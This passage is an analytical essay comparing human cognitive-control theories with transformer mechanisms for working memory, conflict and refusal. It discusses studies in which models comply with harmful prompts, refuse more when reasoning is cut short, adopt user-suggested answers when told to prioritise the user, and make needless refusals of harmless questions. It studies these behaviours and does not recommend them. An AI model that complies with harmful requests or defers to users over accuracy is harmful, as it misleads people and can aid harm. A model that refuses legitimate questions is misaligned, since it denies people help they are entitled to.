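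Even when a model drifts from its instructions in a long conversation, the problem is in retrieving the goal rather than maintaining it. Braver attributes this kind of problem to reactive control, which fails when the trigger isn't noticeable enough. The model is more like a person with a faint reminder than one whose working memory is full.

### Gates that a small transformer learned

A stronger reply is that transformers can learn to select what to remember in roughly the way brains do. In one account, the basal ganglia and thalamus gate working memory. An input gate controls whether information enters and where it is stored, and an output gate controls which stored item guides the response. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer would develop such gates without having them built in.

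Their model read a series of entries, each with an instruction, one of two memory registers and a symbol. It had to judge whether the symbol matched the one currently in that register. The new symbol then replaced the old one if the instruction was "store", and the old one stayed if it was "ignore". The model had only two layers, with two attention heads in each and no MLPs. After training, it made no errors on new sequences.

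The first layer gathered the information in each entry at the position of its symbol. In the second layer, the keys worked as input gates, with "store" entries receiving 87% of the attention and "ignore" entries 0.4%. Replacing a "store" entry's keys with the ones it would have had as an "ignore" entry moved attention away from it every time. The queries worked as output gates. Changing the register only in the query made the model look up the other register's symbol.

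Traylor and colleagues then trained 20 more models from different random starting points. Five made no errors, and three of those quickly developed the full gating pattern. The other 15 were between 94% and 99.99% accurate, although many failed the tests for gating. Gating seems to go with the best performance, but a transformer can do nearly as well without it.

These gates select information as the brain's do, but they don't keep anything active. Ignored and stored symbols both stay in the cache, but later queries match only the keys of the stored ones. The model labels an entry when it reads it and retrieves the entry when it has to answer. Training also scored only the answers, so it didn't reward the model for using a symbol between those two steps. This supports the original objection, because the transformer solved a working-memory task by retrieval. Traylor and colleagues acknowledge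 that their models lack human memory limits, and they did not test whether the mechanism would work with more registers or unfamiliar symbols.

Part of Braver's distinction still applies to language models, because a rule can affect processing before a request arrives or only afterwards, regardless of the resources this takes. But people switch modes when they have more to remember, and there is no longer a reason to expect a model to do the same. If a model did switch, competition for attention would be a more likely explanation than a full memory.

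### A race with a fixed finish

People take longer over hard decisions, and the stop-signal task depends on this variation. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* builds on a standard explanation, in which a person adds up evidence until there is enough to respond:

new total = old total + ln(P(observation if answer 1 is right) / P(observation if answer 2 is right))

The person responds when the total reaches an upper or a lower threshold. If every observation is twice as likely under answer 1, each adds 0.69 to the total, so reaching a threshold of 3 takes five observations. If every observation is only 1.2 times as likely, each adds 0.18, so it takes 17.

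A 32-layer model applies 32 layers to every token, so it can't run a few more when two responses are close. The order of events within the pass still matters. But in the race model of human control, stopping fails because the stop process finishes too late, whereas in a forward pass all processing finishes at the last layer and the stronger signal determines the output. Looped models apply more layers, but if the number of loops is fixed, every token still gets the same amount of processing.

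Generated tokens can supply the missing duration. A reasoning model might write 50 tokens before its final response or 5,000, and this reasoning resembles human deliberation more than an ordinary reply does, because an ordinary reply commits the model to something from the first word. But more tokens don't necessarily mean more evidence. In the standard model, observations are independent, whereas each sentence of a reasoning trace depends on the sentences before it. In the distilled Llama model that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, the first sentence often determined the outcome, and the remaining text added little deliberation.

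The human model also predicts the mistakes that hurried decisions produce. In the flanker task, very fast responses are less accurate than chance when the neighbouring symbols conflict with the target. *A Normative Theory* reproduces this, because the neighbours pull the total towards the wrong answer before the target pulls it back. If reasoning works similarly, cutting it short should expose the prepotent response. When Yin and colleagues cut reasoning short, their models refused more often. On this reading, refusal was the prepotent response and complying took further processing. The comparison with human self-control usually assumes the reverse.

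A simpler explanation is that cutting the reasoning short also brings the model to the template tokens that open its final response, where training may have made refusals more likely. Researchers could test this by inserting the same ending after an equally long stretch of unrelated text.

### Is there a controller?

In Braver's account, conflict is one thing that can call up a goal, and the brain may have a region that detects conflict. Nobody has identified a separate conflict monitor in a transformer. The attention head that Frank calls a gate responds to sensitive words, and nothing suggests that it compares two possible answers.

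Sun and colleagues come closest to claiming that language models have a monitoring system. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 2B, then grouped those that respond to similar texts into 270 "parcels", by analogy with brain regions. Another language model named each parcel based on the texts that activated it most strongly. On 520 harmful prompts, the parcels named "Legal-Moral Evaluation" and "Privacy and Refusal Engine" were more active when Gemma refused, and "Illicit Behaviour Processing" and "Concrete Action Processing" were more active when it complied. Sun and colleagues conclude that when refusal fails, the model shifts from monitoring and evaluation to planning and carrying out a procedure, and that the main problem isn't a failure to represent the harm.

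The researchers averaged activity over Gemma's whole response, so the measurements don't show whether the parcels that differed played a part in the decision to refuse. Refusals often mention law and ethics, and harmful answers often consist of steps. Parcels that respond to those kinds of text would differ even if they played no part in the decision. A good control would be to have Gemma read refusals and harmful answers that another model wrote. If the same parcels differed, the contrast would reflect the text and not how Gemma came to write it.

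Averaging activity across tokens also removes its timing. A parcel with activity of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at four tokens has the same average as one with activity of 2 at every token, although the first resembles a reactive burst and the second resembles sustained control.

The parcels' names don't establish the conclusion either. Human raters approved 56 of 60 sampled descriptions at least in part, but they were judging whether the descriptions fitted the texts. A parcel can be named "evaluation" because it responds to moral language, even if it doesn't evaluate anything.

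Steering provides better evidence. When Sun and colleagues strengthened a few parcels associated with refusal and weakened a few associated with compliance, Gemma's refusal rate on the same prompts rose from 38.3% to 98.6%. The parcels can therefore affect whether the model refuses. But a model that refused everything would also score well on harmful prompts. The researchers treat this version of Gemma as a base model, so its failures to refuse before steering may show only that nobody had trained it to refuse.

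*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for conflict more directly, though not in refusals. It counts conflict as high when a model represents two competing answers about equally strongly. When told to prioritise the user, models adopted an externally suggested answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. In the contrasting condition, the rate fell from 11% to 7%, so the gap between the conditions grew from 28 to 46 percentage points. The paper suggests that models may track conflict and use it to regulate their answers.

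This pattern doesn't require a monitor, because the same push changes the probabilities more when the answers are evenly matched. Suppose an instruction adds or subtracts 1 from the log-odds of an answer. An answer that starts at 50% moves to 73% or 27%, a gap of 46 points, while one that starts at 12% moves to 27% or 5%, a gap of 22. To show that a model monitors conflict, researchers would need to find a signal that tracks how close the competition is, then change that signal alone and see whether the model follows the instruction more closely.

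The best defence of the comparison is that human control may not need a separate controller either. *A Normative Theory* combines evidence about the cue and evidence about the probe in the same calculation, with no separate process supervising it. A language model's lack of a separate monitor therefore rules out a close anatomical parallel, but a refusal can still be reactive in the sense that the request triggers it.

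### Refusal as classification

A refusal might also involve no control at all. A spam filter sorts messages into two classes, each with a fixed outcome, and doesn't have to overcome a tendency to deliver the ones it blocks. A chat model may likewise have learned to respond to certain requests with "I'm sorry", with no competing answer to suppress.

Much of the evidence fits the view that refusal is a form of classification. Older open models refuse in stock phrases, a linear readout at the end of the prompt predicts refusals almost perfectly, and in some models safety training mainly changed the first few tokens of the response. If classification explains these refusals, refusing is the prepotent response to such requests, and neither proactive nor reactive control applies.

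Classifying the request can't fully explain why a model begins to answer and then stops. It is also a less natural explanation when a refusal depends on a temporary rule, such as a notice that a museum isn't taking questions about its collection that day. For ordinary refusals, whether classification is enough of an explanation depends on what we take the model's default to be.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, offer a way to make this precise. Their artificial agent has a simple default policy, π₀, and a full policy, π, that chooses its actions. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Training maximises

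expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π given π₀)]

The first L measures how complex the default is, and the second measures how far the full policy departs from it. λ sets how heavily both count. The departure is a KL divergence, the measure Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with base models.

Two networks of the same size and with the same inputs represented the default policy and the full policy. On a Stroop task, the default policy learned to read the word regardless of the instruction. The full policy overrode it when the instruction was to name the colour and the word named a different one, and the two policies diverged most on those trials. In a navigation task, lesioning the full policy made the agent head for the more common destination even when the instruction specified the other one.

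If we take the base model as the default, many refusals depart a long way from it and count as controlled. But suppose the default is a crude rule that refuses 95% of questions mentioning a weapon. When someone asks how to make one, the full policy also refuses 95% of the time, and the divergence is zero. When someone asks how a museum preserves one, the full policy refuses only 5% of the time, and the divergence is

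0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.65

Here the controlled response is to answer, and a needless refusal is the slip, like reading the word in the Stroop task.

A transformer has no separate default network to inspect, so researchers would have to estimate the default. They could use the simple program that Mishra and colleagues built from words and word pairs as a stand-in. When the program and the model agree, classification by wording is enough to explain the response. A disagreement could reflect control, but the model may just be a better classifier.

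The theory also differs from Braver's in where the burden of control falls. Reinforcement learning for chat models often includes a similar penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model, but this penalty applies only during training, not when the finished model responds.

### One process with several settings

Moskovitz and colleagues show how a single objective can produce what looks like two systems, though they distinguish automatic from controlled behaviour rather than proactive from reactive control. *A Normative Theory* suggests something similar about Braver's two modes. In its account of the AX-CPT, evidence about the cue builds up while the cue is visible and decays during the wait for the probe. When the probe appears, retrieval rebuilds that evidence while evidence about the probe accumulates.

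Suppose two people each have evidence of 2 for an A cue, then wait five seconds for the probe. The first person's evidence decays at a rate of 0.1 per second, so 2 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 1.2 remains when the probe appears. The second person's decays at 0.5 per second, so only 2 × e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.16 remains. If retrieval then adds 0.5 per second while the decay continues, the second person's evidence is back to about 0.7 two seconds later. The first person looks proactive and the second reactive, but the same process describes both, and intermediate settings give mixtures.

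Strong encoding of the cue produces fast errors on AY trials. Faster decay mainly affects BX trials, and retrieval mostly changes the slower responses.

This suits transformers better than a choice between two modes, because a model could carry part of a rule forward and look up the rest. A single scale from proactive to reactive would still be too simple, because more of one mode would mean less of the other. Braver allows that people may use both at once, and separate settings for encoding and retrieval would permit that. Both settings have plausible counterparts in a transformer. Keys affect how easy a rule is to find, and queries affect whether the model looks for it. Traylor and colleagues changed each without changing the other. Decay has no direct counterpart, since a cached vector doesn't fade, but competition from other text could have a similar effect.

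Psychologists can estimate the human settings from the spread of response times. With a language model, researchers would have to intervene instead. In the museum task, they could use the attention-blocking test to calculate

share carried forward = effect of the notice with attention blocked / effect without blocking

If the notice normally cuts errors by 30 percentage points but cuts them by only 9 with attention blocked, the share of the effect that remains is 0.3. That figure would overstate how much the model usually relies on carried information if that information is mainly a backup.

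The flexibility of such an account is also its main weakness, because enough adjustable settings can fit almost any pattern of errors. The settings would be informative only if values measured in one experiment predicted the results of another. People's scores on different control tasks correlate only weakly, which is a reason not to assume that such predictions would succeed.

### What the comparison still predicts

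Saying that a harm signal appears at layer 12 of the request's last token is more exact than calling the refusal reactive. But the comparison with human control sometimes lets us predict which mistakes the model will make, which we can't do from the signal's location.

One example is the prediction that preparing to answer leads to more AY errors. It doesn't depend on maintenance taking effort, and knowing where the harm signal appears wouldn't lead someone to make it.

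Proactive control biases how people perceive an event as well as how they respond to it. If a model does something similar, a warning about a topic should improve its recognition of disguised requests more when it comes before the request than after. This is possible because the attention mask allows only earlier text to change how the model processes the request's own tokens. But the mask alone is no reason to expect better recognition, since an earlier warning could instead make the model refuse more of everything. Measuring discriminability and response bias separately would distinguish these outcomes.

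The comparison adds least when a plainly harmful request arrives without earlier context. If a compliant word leads at layer 18 and a refusal word overtakes it by layer 30, calling this "late override" predicts nothing further. The comparison also predicts nothing further if no compliant word ever leads and the model writes "I'm sorry".
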